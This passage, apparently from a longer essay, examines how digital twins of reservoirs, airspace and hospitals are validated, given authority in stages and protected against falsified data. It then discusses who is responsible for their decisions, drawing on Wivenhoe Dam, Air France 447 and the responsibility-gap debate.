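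Participation can also harm a minority. If 20,000 townspeople and 40 farmers voted on the price of a flooded field, the townspeople could set it at almost nothing. The farmers need some protection that a majority can't remove, such as guaranteed compensation. They might also want something other than a higher price. For example, they might accept 300,000 euros if the owner paid within a month and never flooded the same fields twice in one year. The second condition would add a limit to the twin's choice rule, and the owner would be unlikely to learn of it from a survey of crop damage.

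## What evidence would justify letting a twin act

Even if the town and the farmers agree on the price of a flooded field, they still need evidence that the twin will handle the next storm well. Its supplier may offer several kinds, and a buyer can easily mistake evidence of good forecasts for evidence that the twin is safe.

### Accuracy, fidelity and safety

Engineers verify a twin by checking that the software does what its designers specified, such as solving its equations correctly. They validate it by checking that the model matches the real system closely enough for a stated use. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how wrong its forecasts might be. In their work on the London airspace twin, Keane and colleagues also use "accuracy" for how closely the twin matches measured data and "fidelity" for how realistically it represents the system, including whether it is complete, has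 enough detail and obeys physical laws.

| Term | Question | How the reservoir's twin could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the software calculate correctly? | It counts the same inflow twice |
| Validation | Does the model fit this reservoir well enough for this use? | Silt has narrowed the outlet, and the model still has the old width |
| Uncertainty quantification | How wrong might a forecast be? | It gives a typical error of 0.3 m when the true figure is 0.6 m |
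| Accuracy | How close are the forecasts to the measurements? | They are half a metre too low on average |
| Fidelity | Does the model include what matters? | It leaves out one of the gates |

A mistake about uncertainty can do as much damage as a bad forecast. In the storm from the earlier example, the twin estimated a 9% risk of overflow with the gates shut. If its typical error were really 0.6 m, the risk would be about 25%.

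Safety is a separate matter, because it depends on the harm that the twin's actions can do. Even a perfectly accurate twin can do harm if its objective function is wrong. If the twin can move the gates by only a few centimetres, it may do little harm even when it is inaccurate. Keane and colleagues make no safety argument for the airspace twin, but they say that any later safety argument would still need the twin to be accurate and realistic enough.

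### Why a good forecaster can be a bad controller

Suppose the dam's engineers phone a farmer upstream before every storm, but nobody enters the calls in the twin's data. In 20 storms out of 100, the farmer reports heavy rain, the engineers open the gates, and the water peaks at 10.9 m. In the other 80, they keep the gates shut and the water peaks at 10.3 m.

A twin that learns only from these records will forecast 10.9 m with the gates open and 10.3 m with them shut. Its forecasts will be right every time as long as the engineers keep phoning the farmer. But if they give it control of the gates, it will keep them shut, because in its data the water is higher when the gates are open. In heavy storms the level will then reach 11.3 m, and the reservoir will overflow.

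The phone call is an unmeasured confounder, meaning that it affects both the action and the outcome but is missing from the data. A twin built on the physics of flowing water wouldn't make this mistake, but a hospital's twin easily could, because doctors choose treatments partly by how ill a patient looks, which may not be in the records.

Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, give a precise definition of what a twin needs before anyone plans actions with it. A twin is "interventionally correct" if, for practically every starting condition x and every sequence of actions a:

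distribution of simulated outcomes, given x and a = distribution of real outcomes if people took actions a, given x

Without further assumptions, records of past decisions can't establish that a twin correctly predicts the effects of actions, however many records there are. This is because nobody observes what would have followed from the actions people didn't take. A randomised trial avoids this problem because it assigns actions at random, so unrecorded information can't influence the choice.

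Records can still prove a twin wrong. Let F be the share of storms in which the reservoir would overflow if the gates always stayed shut. Then:

f ≤ F ≤ f + u

Here f is the share of storms in which the gates stayed shut and the reservoir overflowed, and u is the share in which the engineers opened the gates. In the example f is zero and u is 20%, so F lies between 0% and 20%. A twin that forecast 30% would be wrong. The twin that learned from the engineers' records forecasts 0%, which is inside the range, so it passes the test even though the true figure is 20%.

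Cornish and colleagues extended this kind of bound to sequences of actions and used it to test Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology. They studied the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis, focusing on the first four hours of treatment with fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They used 5% of the patients' records to choose 1,442 hypotheses about Pulse's average results, each of which had to be true if Pulse was correct, and tested them on the rest.

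The data contradicted Pulse on ten physiological quantities. For chloride in the blood, 24 of the 94 hypotheses failed, and Pulse's values were consistently too low. With the older bounds, only one of 46 failed, so much of the increase in detected failures came from looking at narrower groups of patients. A simple comparison of simulated and recorded values would have misled a buyer. In one pair of cases, Pulse's values looked closer to the records where the test found an error than where it found none.

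A developer can act on results like these, for instance by repairing the chloride model. But the hypotheses that the tests did not reject may still be false, and the method assumes that future patients will resemble those in the records, who were treated between 2001 and 2012.

The best evidence therefore comes from acting and seeing what happens. In *A digital twin should make a risky claim*, a comment in *Nature Physics*, De Domenico, d'Andrea and colleagues (2026) argue that the term should mean a model that people can update, test by intervening and show to have failed, rather than just a digital replica. At the reservoir, the engineers could write down the twin's forecast on a dry day, open one gate by 10 cm and measure how far the water falls. If the twin forecast a drop of 3 to 5 cm and the water falls by 1 cm, something is wrong with the model or the gate. The test costs almost nothing,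 but it can't show how the twin would cope with every gate open in a storm.

### The assurance case for the London airspace twin

One good forecast doesn't justify much on its own, so engineers in safety-critical fields combine their evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is good enough for a stated use. Its main benefit is that critics can see which evidence supports each claim and what the team has assumed.

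Keane and colleagues are building a case whose goal claim is that the twin has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses. Six pieces of context narrow this claim by defining the airspace (between 19,500 and 66,000 feet), the training course, the twin itself, "sufficient fidelity", "sufficient accuracy" and the intended uses. The only use the case covers is estimating the results of possible instructions so that people can train and test AI agents.

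Four strategies divide the argument into parts. Below them are 11 main property claims, which are specific statements that evidence can support.

| Strategy | What the team compares it with | One of its property claims |
|---|---|---|
| Data pipeline | The real world | The data have sufficient quality and integrity |
| Virtual airspace | Data from the pipeline | It replays past flights accurately enough |
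| Flight predictor | Replayed flights | It quantifies its uncertainty well enough |
| AI agents | Performance standards, including experienced controllers' results | People can assess the agents on key measures |

Each part relies on the one above it. The team checks the predictor against replayed flights, so an error in the radar data could affect both and go unnoticed.

One branch under the flight predictor covers the claim that simulated descents of Boeing 737-800s vary in the same way as real ones. The 737-800 is the most common aircraft in the airspace, and descent is the hardest phase of flight to model. As evidence, the team compared simulated and real descents on airspeed, rate of descent and time taken to reach the bottom.

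The simulated descent times would have to shift by 31.8 seconds on average to match the real ones. At the moment when they differ most, the simulated and real shares of aircraft that have finished descending are about 16 percentage points apart.

The branch also lists its assumptions. One is that airspeed is relevant, which the team justifies by its connection to distance travelled. Another is that these two statistical measures are suitable. The most questionable is that there is no fixed threshold for failure. The team instead looks at whether the distributions appear similar and whether new versions of the model improve on old ones. There may be no good threshold to borrow, but without one, no result could show that the claim is false, so it isn't yet a risky claim by the standard of De Domenico and colleagues.

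Other branches set requirements that the system could fail to meet. One requires GPT-5, a language model that writes practice scenarios to order, to meet every specification in the team's basic tests, such as a given number of aircraft on a given number of routes. It does so once software has pointed out its mistakes. Another branch requires the predictor's best single forecast to beat BADA, the industry's standard model. Pepper and colleagues tested this on a week of real traffic. For descending 737-800s, the twin's average error was 27% lower than BADA's for airspeed and 44% lower for rate of descent.

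That is a clear improvement on the standard model, but it doesn't make the forecast good enough for controlling aircraft. The average error in the rate of descent was still 566 feet per minute. If an error of that size lasted for two minutes, the forecast height would be wrong by more than 1,100 feet, which is more than the vertical separation standard. The test week, in July 2019, also falls within the three months covered by the training data, so the result is little evidence of how well the model would forecast in winter or in later years.

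### How well the twin copies the college's exams

A separate check is whether the exams that Hawk and Falcon took in the twin kept the conflicts the examiners planned. If an aircraft climbs faster in the twin than in the training college's simulator, a planned conflict might disappear, and the exam would be easier.

Carvell and colleagues replayed human trainees' instructions from the college's simulator in the twin and compared the aircraft's paths. Instructors suggested that the paths should differ by no more than 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically, half the distances controllers must keep between aircraft. The instructors thought smaller errors were unlikely to change which aircraft came into conflict.

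| Exam | Runs compared | Aircraft within both limits | Average horizontal error | Average vertical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

In every exam, fewer than 8% of the aircraft were outside the limits, and the team checked each of those by hand to confirm that the deviation hadn't created or removed a conflict. The manual check matters because the limits apply to each aircraft separately. If two aircraft were each off by 2.5 nautical miles in opposite directions, the gap between them could change by 5 nautical miles, the whole separation standard. With average errors of about a quarter of a mile, such cases must be rare.

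The result is good evidence that the agents sat roughly the same exams as the trainees, but it tells us nothing about real flights because both sides of the comparison are simulations. The team also left out aircraft that had received instructions the twin doesn't use.

Keane and colleagues do not yet claim to have assured the twin, even for training agents. They describe their assurance case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce, and it leaves out security, ethics and most questions of explanation. They say that for use with real traffic, they would need to set stricter thresholds, look for ways the twin could fail, and judge it by bad cases as well as averages.

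They also leave open whether anyone can assure the twin and an agent separately. Their case assumes that this is possible, but they point out that the two together might behave in ways that tests of each would not reveal. Separate assurance seems unlikely to be enough when the agent has learned about aircraft only from the twin.

### "It passed in the twin, so it is safe in the world"

A supplier might argue for an agent like this:

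1. The agent acted safely in every test in the twin.
2. The tests covered the situations it will meet.
3. The twin responds to the agent's actions as the real system would.
4. The agent will get the same information in use as it got in the tests.
5. So the agent will be safe in use.

Whether tests can show that the agent acted safely depends on what they measured. Falcon kept its aircraft apart throughout its exams and still failed on safety. The airspace twin now has an automatic check for the problem the examiners found. So a team can test for safety, but only after someone has worked out what to measure.

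It is harder to show that the tests covered enough situations. In the airspace twin, Pepper and colleagues still have to set up emergencies by hand, such as radio failures and losses of cabin pressure. The twin doesn't yet support holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait. A language model can write thousands of new scenarios, but they will mostly be variations on what its users thought to ask for.

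The main objection is that an agent can learn the errors in how its training twin responds. Keane and colleagues mention a common mistake in the records, where the instruction "descend when ready" appears as "descend now". A simulated aircraft would then start down at once, while a real pilot might wait. They correct for this with radar data. Without that correction, an agent could have learned to rely on prompt descents and would still have passed every test, because the aircraft in the tests would also have descended promptly.

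More testing in the same twin doesn't correct an error in the twin's model. Suppose silt in the outlet means a release lowers the reservoir by only 0.2 m, while the twin's model still uses 0.4 m. In the earlier storm, the twin's estimate of the risk of overflow after a release is 0.4%, but the true risk is 2.3%. A thousand simulated storms would produce about four overflows, and a million would produce about 4,000. The larger run gives a more precise estimate, but it is still too low by a factor of about six. Testing the agent on exercises it has never seen doesn't solve this either if they use the same simulated outlet.

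Engineers can reduce the problem by testing the agent in a second model, built by another team from different data. They can also measure the real outlet, which is worth more because two teams may still make the same mistake, particularly if both start from the same textbook or the same survey of the riverbed.

The information available can also differ between tests and live use. For past flights, the airspace twin can use wind data that meteorologists corrected afterwards, but a live system has only the forecast. Messages can also arrive late. The team wants the exchange between twin and agent to fit within one radar update, about six seconds.

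Testing an agent in a twin is much better at showing that it isn't ready for the world than at showing that it is. An agent that fails in a reasonably good twin probably isn't ready, and finding that out takes only computing time. A pass is a good reason to move on to a more demanding test.

### How many decisions a trial needs

If a twin fails in a share p of its decisions, and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing none in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the owner needs enough decisions to bring this chance down to 5% when p is 0.001:

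n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So the trial needs about 3,000 decisions in a row without a failure, or about 4,700 in total if there is one failure. The table applies this calculation to a dam with 20 storms a year and a hospital whose twin assigns 360 beds a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free decisions | Time at the dam | Time at the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 years | Less than a day |
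| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 years | 8 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1,500 years | 12 weeks |

The hospital's eight days are limited evidence because the decisions aren't fully independent. If the twin does well on 3,000 decisions about summer patients over eight days in June, that doesn't show how it would perform in a winter with influenza. Reviewers also have to notice the failures. If they recognise only half of the bad assignments, the hospital needs twice as many decisions for the same level of evidence.

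A trial can't provide this evidence for the dam, and it couldn't for the Maeslant barrier either. Owners of such systems have to rely on tests of the parts, small interventions and a backup that doesn't share the twin's faults. They should also say that the resulting figure is estimated rather than observed.

A change to the model may restart the count. Updating the water level doesn't, because the same model is using a new reading. But if engineers change how the model calculates inflow, the 3,000 decisions were made by the old version of the twin. A twin that keeps adjusting its own model never accumulates a record. Keane and colleagues report that European and American aviation regulators regard such real-time learning as incompatible with current certification.

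Owners can save some of the old evidence by running both versions on the same recorded cases. A new version can fail only where the old one would have failed or where the two disagree, so:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of decisions that differ

If the old version's rate is below 1 in 1,000 and the two versions disagree in 20 of 50,000 recorded bed assignments, the new version's rate is below about 1 in 700. Reviewers can examine those 20 cases. The calculation assumes that the recorded cases are typical of future ones, and it is less reliable where one decision changes the choices available for the next.

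### Giving a twin authority in stages

No single test is enough, so it makes sense to extend a twin's authority gradually. At each stage, people can learn something they couldn't have learned at the stage before.

| Stage | What the twin does | What people can learn | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Makes decisions about past cases | Whether its forecasts fit what people actually did | Live data, and the results of different actions |
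| Shadow running | Makes decisions on live data that nobody carries out | Whether readings arrive late, damaged or not at all | The results of its own actions |
| Advice | Makes recommendations to an operator | The results of the recommendations that operators accept | The ones they reject |
| Limited action | Acts by itself within narrow limits | The results of its own small actions | Anything outside those limits |

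Replay takes few resources and helps locate errors. Keane and colleagues can run past flights through the virtual airspace without any forecasting, so any errors must come from the data or from how the software represents them. For shadow running, they propose comparing the live data with the historical records for the same period, once those records are available.

A twin's record at the advice stage can overstate how well it would perform alone. If operators accept recommendations only when they already agree, the accepted ones will turn out well partly because the operators knew things the twin didn't.

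Letting the twin act in a limited way removes this problem if the owner randomly chooses when it acts. At the reservoir, the twin could control one gate in dry weather, within 10 cm of its normal position, on a randomly chosen half of the days, and engineers would control it on the rest. Both choices are harmless, so nobody bears an unfair risk, and comparing the two sets of days measures the effect of the twin's decisions.

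Success at one stage justifies authority only in similar conditions. A year of good decisions in dry weather is a reason to let the twin manage two gates in dry weather, but it is very little evidence of how the twin would perform in storms.

### Drift, and when to take authority away

Evidence that justified letting a twin act last year may not justify it now, because silt builds up and sensors age. The simplest way to detect this drift is to store every forecast and compare it with what happened. The errors should average about zero.

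Detecting a fault by checking a twin's forecasts against live results can take a long time. At the reservoir, a typical forecast error is 0.3 m. If silt makes every forecast 0.2 m too low, the engineers would need about 20 forecasts to have an 84% chance of noticing, using a test that gives a false alarm about one time in 20. With 20 storms a year, that means about a year of bad forecasts. Keane and colleagues call this kind of live validation a lagging indicator.

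The owner should therefore monitor what goes into the twin as well. Software can raise an alarm when readings are too old or when conditions fall outside the twin's tested range. Keane and colleagues suggest that such an alarm could one day prompt an agent to hand back control. To define the range, they would group past flights by characteristics and draw a boundary around each group. Such a boundary would catch a storm larger than any before it, but not a clogged gauge that shows an ordinary level.

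It is best to write the conditions for withdrawing authority before the twin has any, while nobody has a reason to make excuses for it. For the reservoir, the twin could lose control of the gates if:

- the latest reading is more than 15 minutes old
- two independent gauges differ by more than 30 cm
- the forecast rain exceeds anything in the tests
- its last ten forecasts were too low by 20 cm or more on average
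- somebody has changed the model, the gates or the river without repeating the tests
- there are signs of tampering

Under the rule about extreme rain, the engineer takes control during the worst storm in the dam's history, when taking over is hardest. The owner could make this easier by handing over control when the forecast first shows such a storm, perhaps two days ahead, and by leaving the safety filter's automatic release in place. Someone who doesn't benefit from the twin's savings should decide when to restore its authority.

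### Protection against falsified data

Trials are weak evidence that a twin can withstand attackers, who can wait until a trial is over and choose the moment when a false reading will do the most damage. *SEAL-DT* (Varlamis, Zindros and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for designing twins that can withstand such attacks and for showing how they did so. It keeps separate records of what happened, what the sensors reported, what the twin accepted as true, what action followed, and what evidence supports each conclusion. A forged message can then be recorded without the twin accepting it as true.

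In one of the five scenarios, a police car approaches a junction and asks the traffic lights for priority, while an attacker sends forged requests. The software checks that each message has a valid credential, comes from an authorised sender, is less than two seconds old and is not a repeat. Accepted messages then go through a separate safety check before they reach the lights.

Under ideal conditions, the system detected all three forged requests. When the attacker sent 50 messages at once, the queue overflowed and the system detected only three of them. Over 100 runs with varied conditions, it detected 28% of the attacks on average. Yet no forged request changed the lights in any run, because no message could take effect until it was verified as genuine. The design doesn't depend on recognising attacks, which is probably the most useful lesson here for owners of other twins.

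All five scenarios were simulations with invented data. Across them, the software passed 114 tests and behaved as intended in 52 variations, such as lost messages and expired permissions. Varlamis and colleagues state that these results show the framework is consistent with its own assumptions but don't establish that it is safe in operation. The simulations included only attacks the researchers had described in advance. Even if the 100 traffic runs were a random sample of real attacks, finding no successful attacks among them would show only that fewer than about 3% succeed.

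Credentials prove only who sent a reading, so if someone tampers with the reservoir's gauge, it will send false levels with a valid signature. To catch this, the owner needs a second gauge on a separate network or a check of whether the level fits the measured inflow. An attacker might move the reading by a centimetre a day so that it looks like drift, which is another reason to compare the gauge with the painted scale on the wall from time to time.

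Responding to an attack can also cause harm. In the hospital scenario of Varlamis and colleagues, a patient monitor starts sending data to an unfamiliar address. The software raises an alert and requests that the network isolate the monitor. A safety check blocks the request because the patient depends on the monitor and has no backup. The check allows isolation only in a version of the scenario where a backup is running. The software records the request and the action taken separately, so an investigator could see what was requested and why it wasn't done.

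## Who is responsible when no person made the decision

Good records can show an investigator what a twin did, but not who is responsible for it. "Responsible" can mean at least four things: causing a harm, being to blame for it, owing an explanation of it (accountability) or owing compensation for it (liability). A flood in Australia shows that different parties can be responsible in each sense, even when people make all the decisions.

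### Four kinds of responsibility at Wivenhoe Dam

During the January 2011 rains, engineers released huge amounts of water from Wivenhoe and Somerset dams, upstream of Brisbane, to keep them from failing. About 23,000 homes and businesses flooded. InDaily Queensland's *Dam devastation* (2022) reports that a court found in 2019 that the engineers' actions had made the flooding worse.

A public inquiry suspected three Wivenhoe Dam engineers of giving a misleading account of their decisions. The Crime and Misconduct Commission announced in *CMC finalises examination of Wivenhoe Dam engineers' conduct* that there was no evidence of a crime or official misconduct. The engineers owed the public an explanation whether or not they were to blame. According to Water Power Magazine, the inquiry reopened its hearings to find out how they had run the dam, and heard 27 witnesses.

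The State of Queensland and SunWater, a state-owned dam operator, agreed to pay 440 million Australian dollars to settle their half of the flood victims' claim (InDaily Queensland, *Palaszczuk government, dam authority to pay $440m to flood victims*, 2021). Seqwater, which owned the dams, appealed instead. After the other two had agreed to settle, the appeal court found in 2021 that the engineers had not been negligent, so Seqwater paid nothing.

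### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harms for which nobody is responsible:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it and can foresee enough of its behaviour.
2. Nobody has enough control or foresight over a machine that learns.
3. So nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

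Matthias says the manual for an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by describing how the machine will behave. If you use a candle properly and burn your house down, you are responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

A learning machine breaks this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an expensive meeting. The lift has changed its own settings since it was installed, so the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, and nobody in the building ordered it. Such errors are also unavoidable in a system that learns by trial and error. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007.

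The first premise is too strict if it means that people must foresee the particular harm. Drunk drivers can't predict whom they will hit, but they are to blame for driving. Before letting the twin control the gates, the reservoir's owner can't predict which storm will lead to a needless release, but can estimate how often such releases will happen. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they don't rule out an error in any given case. But they are enough to make the owner responsible for the choice to delegate, which imposed a known risk on the farmers. Sven Nyholm made a related argument in 2018, that machines usually act under the supervision and authority of people, who remain responsible. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without a proper warning.

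People who are responsible for delegating a decision aren't always to blame for the outcome. An owner who tested the twin well, kept a backup and had good reason to think it safer than the alternatives may have delegated responsibly, even if the fields flood.

The first premise is also much more plausible for blame than for the other kinds of responsibility. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but an owner can owe an explanation or compensation for something that nobody foresaw. Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that there is no gap, because our ways of holding others responsible are varied and flexible.

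The second premise applies to fewer twins than it may seem. Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct a system whose rules are written down, and the reservoir's model predictive controller has a written model, objective and limits. Owners can also stop a learned policy from changing after it has been tested and put a safety filter around it. They lose the most control when they let a twin keep learning during operation, which they usually don't have to do.

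Matthias thinks that society has to use machines that learn, because simpler machines can't handle tasks such as traffic control. That may be true of some tasks, but software whose behavior people specified in advance has decided when to close the Maeslant barrier since 1997.

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) discusses unforeseen harms, which people also tend to confuse with unforeseeable ones. Perhaps nobody at the dam expected weed to clog the gauge, but they could have learned of the risk by asking the people who clean it.

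Even if both premises held, people could prevent most gaps by assigning duties in advance. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a gap appears depends on the arrangements people make while developing a technology, not on the technology alone. For example, before the twin controls anything, the reservoir's owner could promise to explain each release and compensate anyone flooded by a mistaken one.

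The weakness of such promises is that the owner may give the duty to a junior manager with no power over the twin. Ben Daya and colleagues distinguish naming a responsible party from building a system that traces decisions, requires justification and imposes consequences. Whoever accepts the duty at the dam should at least be able to switch the twin off and buy a second gauge.

This leaves a small gap in blame, because a twin that careful people had good reason to use will sometimes cause harm they could not reasonably have foreseen. Nobody is to blame then, as with some ordinary accidents. Matthias points out that society already shares the cost of those accidents through taxes and insurance. The farmers still need an explanation and compensation, and people can arrange for both beforehand.

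### Many contributors, each with a small share

A more common difficulty is that too many people are involved. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980.

Suppose the reservoir's true level is 10.0 m. The gauge reads 5 cm too high, which is within the supplier's tolerance, and the installer mounted it in a way that adds another 5 cm, which is within the installer's tolerance. The twin opens the gates when the gauge reads above about 10.08 m. Either error alone would give a reading of 10.05 m, and the gates would stay shut. Together they give 10.10 m, so the twin opens the gates and floods the fields.

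Each firm can truthfully say that its error was harmless by itself and within the agreed limits. The mistake was that nobody added the errors up, so someone needs to be assigned that job before the twin gets control of the gates.

In other cases, each of several parties could have prevented the whole harm. One party's failure doesn't make another's any smaller, so three people who each skipped an essential check can all be fully to blame, even though their shares of compensation have to add up to 100%.

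### Tracing a wrongful release

In the larger fault described earlier, weed makes the gauge read 40 cm too high. The twin announces a release, waits 30 seconds for an objection and opens the gates. With a correct reading, it would have kept them shut. The farmers lose 300,000 euros.

| Party | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge supplier | How often weed clogs this type of gauge | Warn buyers, or add a fault signal |
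| Model developer | That the software trusts a clogged gauge as much as a clean one | Test the twin with false readings |
| Integrator, who connected the gauge, twin and gates | That one faulty gauge could open the gates | Connect a second gauge and pause releases when the two disagree |
| Owner | All of the above, by asking, and how little time the operator had | Pay for a second gauge, or withhold authority from the twin |
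| Operator | That the gauge and the model differed by 40 cm, if the screen showed it | Cancel within 30 seconds |
| Regulator | That the owner's safety case relied on one gauge | Refuse permission until there were two |

On these facts, most of the blame belongs to the owner, who could have discovered every weakness and had the money and authority to correct them. The integrator comes next, since its job was to connect the parts safely. The regulator can't inspect every cable, but it can be expected to ask a question as basic as what happens when a gauge fails.

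The operator has the best defence. The model and the gauge can differ by 40 cm by chance, and 30 seconds is too short to go and read the scale on the dam wall. Without that check, the operator was right to let the release go ahead, because there was too little evidence of a fault to justify blocking it.

Different facts would change the answer. If the supplier had known that weed caused large errors and hidden it, it would deserve much more of the blame, and the developer perhaps none. If a second gauge had been sounding an alarm for an hour, the operator's defence would fail.

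### The moral crumple zone

The public may blame the operator for an automated system's failure even if the operator had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a person in this position to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that the person protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly manually. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The two control sticks were not linked, so neither pilot could feel what the other was doing. Airbus knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. News reports concentrated on the pilots'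 confusion, and a typical one mentioned the replacement programme only in its second half.

Elish argues that certification makes this kind of blame likely. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a handover that goes wrong counts as the pilot's failure. The reservoir's 30-second countdown could have the same effect. Once the manual says that the engineer can cancel any release, the owner can blame the engineer for not cancelling every wrong one.

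Blame can shift years after an accident. In May 2026, a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 crash. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as calling the two companies "solely and entirely responsible". The court fined each company the maximum of 225,000 euros. A lower court had cleared both in 2023, but prosecutors appealed. The companies said they would appeal, so the 17-year legal battle is likely to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). The verdict supports Elish's view that the early focus on the pilots was too narrow, though "solely" seems to go too far in the other direction.

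Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish notes that the technicians could not have seen the fault, and that investigators had found it before the public heard about the accidents. The risk of a crumple zone is therefore greatest just after a dramatic accident, when people can see the operator but not the software. Her evidence is a handful of well-known cases, drawn mostly from American press coverage, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

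Elish also accepts that operators can make accidents worse. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct display of the water level and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Judging an operator fairly has to start with what they could see and do, and effective oversight depends on the same conditions.

### When several organisations' twins interact

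Suppose two dams with different owners feed the same river, which can carry 500 cubic metres of water per second through a town downstream without flooding. Each owner's digital twin assumes that the other dam is releasing 150. In a storm, each twin releases 300 and calculates a safe total of 450. The actual total is 600, and the town floods even though both twins worked as designed and stayed within their limits.

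Burr and colleagues describe a "swarm" configuration, in which several agents coordinate through a shared twin and produce collective behaviour that nobody can trace to a single component. People can still assign responsibility for that behaviour because somebody decided to connect the agents. In the river example, the problem was that nobody had connected the twins, but each owner knew about the other dam and could have asked for its release plan.

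The engineers at Wivenhoe also depended on other organisations for information. Their manual gave 4,000 cubic metres per second as the highest flow that would do no damage at Moggill, downstream. According to *Advice of John Jerrard QC concerning examination of material* (Jerrard, 2012), Brisbane City Council told them at 12:45 a.m. on 10 January, four days into the flood, that the safe limit was lower. They then kept the flow below 3,500 until 2:30 that afternoon, when the rising reservoir forced them to release more.

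If twins run both dams, there may be no time for a phone call. Ben Daya and colleagues warn that connected twins can make decisions across organisations that have different incentives and accountability arrangements. The dam owners could agree a limit for the whole river, such as 250 cubic metres per second each, and make one body responsible for monitoring the total. If the total was too high, that body would have to explain why to the town, unless one of the owners had broken the agreement.

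### What a decision record should contain

A decision record is a stored account of the data, model version, options and authority behind one decision. The flood at Wivenhoe Dam shows why people should make this record when they make the decision. The dam's manual set out four strategies, W1 to W4, for running it in a flood. During the flood, the engineers reported using W2 on 8 and 9 January. In their March report, they wrote that they had skipped W2 and moved straight from W1 to W3 on the morning of 8 January.

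The inquiry concluded that the March report was misleading. Jerrard, a retired judge who advised the Crime and Misconduct Commission, found an innocent explanation in the manual, where the flowchart pointed to W2 but the definition of W2 ruled it out. He thought the engineers had paid little attention to the strategies' names but had followed the manual's objectives. He wrote that the senior engineer could have saved a great deal of time by announcing and recording a strategy.

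For the reservoir's twin, a useful record of the release might look like this:

| Entry | Example | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Data as received | Gauge reading of 10.4 m, taken at 14:00 and received at 14:01 | Whether the reading was wrong or late |
| Model version | Version 12, which had estimated 10.0 m | Whether a rerun gives the same result |
| Options considered | Gates shut, €912,000; release, €338,000 | Whether the twin overlooked a better option |
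| Uncertainty | Typical error of 0.3 m; overflow risks of 9.1% and 0.4% | Whether the twin was overconfident |
| Limits in force | River may rise by half a metre an hour at most | Whether the release broke a limit |
| Authority | Operations director, 3 March; releases allowed without approval | Who gave the twin this power |

The record should also include what the operator saw and did. Bonagiri and colleagues want affected people to be able to tell whether an action came from a person, the twin, a person using the twin, or an institution acting on the twin's output. Otherwise, a supplier can say that a professional made the final judgement, while the professional says that the software did.

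The owner has to preserve the model exactly as it was when it opened the gates. After the flood, engineers will clean the gauge and perhaps correct the model. If an investigator then runs the new version with the correct water level, it will keep the gates shut, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that somebody had opened them by hand. *Digital Twins Are Not Enough. We Need Decision Twins* (Srivastava and Bunge, 2026) gives the example of a city that finds an error in its drainage map after a flood. The city should correct the map but keep the version it used, and add corrections to the original record without overwriting it. It should also find other decisions that relied on the map and name someone to review those still in effect.

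Preserving the model is harder when a supplier runs it on its own computers and replaces it every few months, because the owner would need the supplier's agreement to keep old versions. If the twin keeps learning, the owner has to save a copy of it for each important decision. A language model may give a different answer when an investigator repeats the question, so the record must also include the original answer.

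### What records cannot settle

The reservoir's record would show that the twin received a false reading of 10.4 m, but only other evidence could show that the water was at 10.0 m. A record also can't show what would have happened if a different decision had been made. Two engineers who reviewed the Wivenhoe flood relied on the same March report. One thought that the flowchart had required W2, but could not tell whether following it would have changed the releases. The other thought that the dam's engineers had followed the manual closely.

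People can also agree on what happened but disagree about the standard for judging it. Maurice Blackburn, the flood victims' law firm, explains that the 2021 appeal court judged the engineers by a more lenient standard, which applies to public authorities. The court also rejected the first court's view that the engineers should have predicted the lake's level by assuming they would release no water. Because of these differences, the appeal court found no negligence where the first court had found it.

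Srivastava and Bunge argue that explaining a decision does not justify it. For example, the reservoir's record could fully explain a release, including the price of farmland, without showing that the price was fair. They also argue that reviewers should judge a decision by what the people involved could reasonably have known at the time, since a bad outcome doesn't prove that those people were careless, and they are still at fault for carelessness when things turn out well.

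### The right to answers and a remedy

The farmers didn't choose the twin, and it floods their land to protect other people. Whoever gave the twin authority therefore morally owes them reasons, even if nobody is to blame. The owner decided to use the algorithm, so saying that the algorithm decided doesn't give the farmers a reason.

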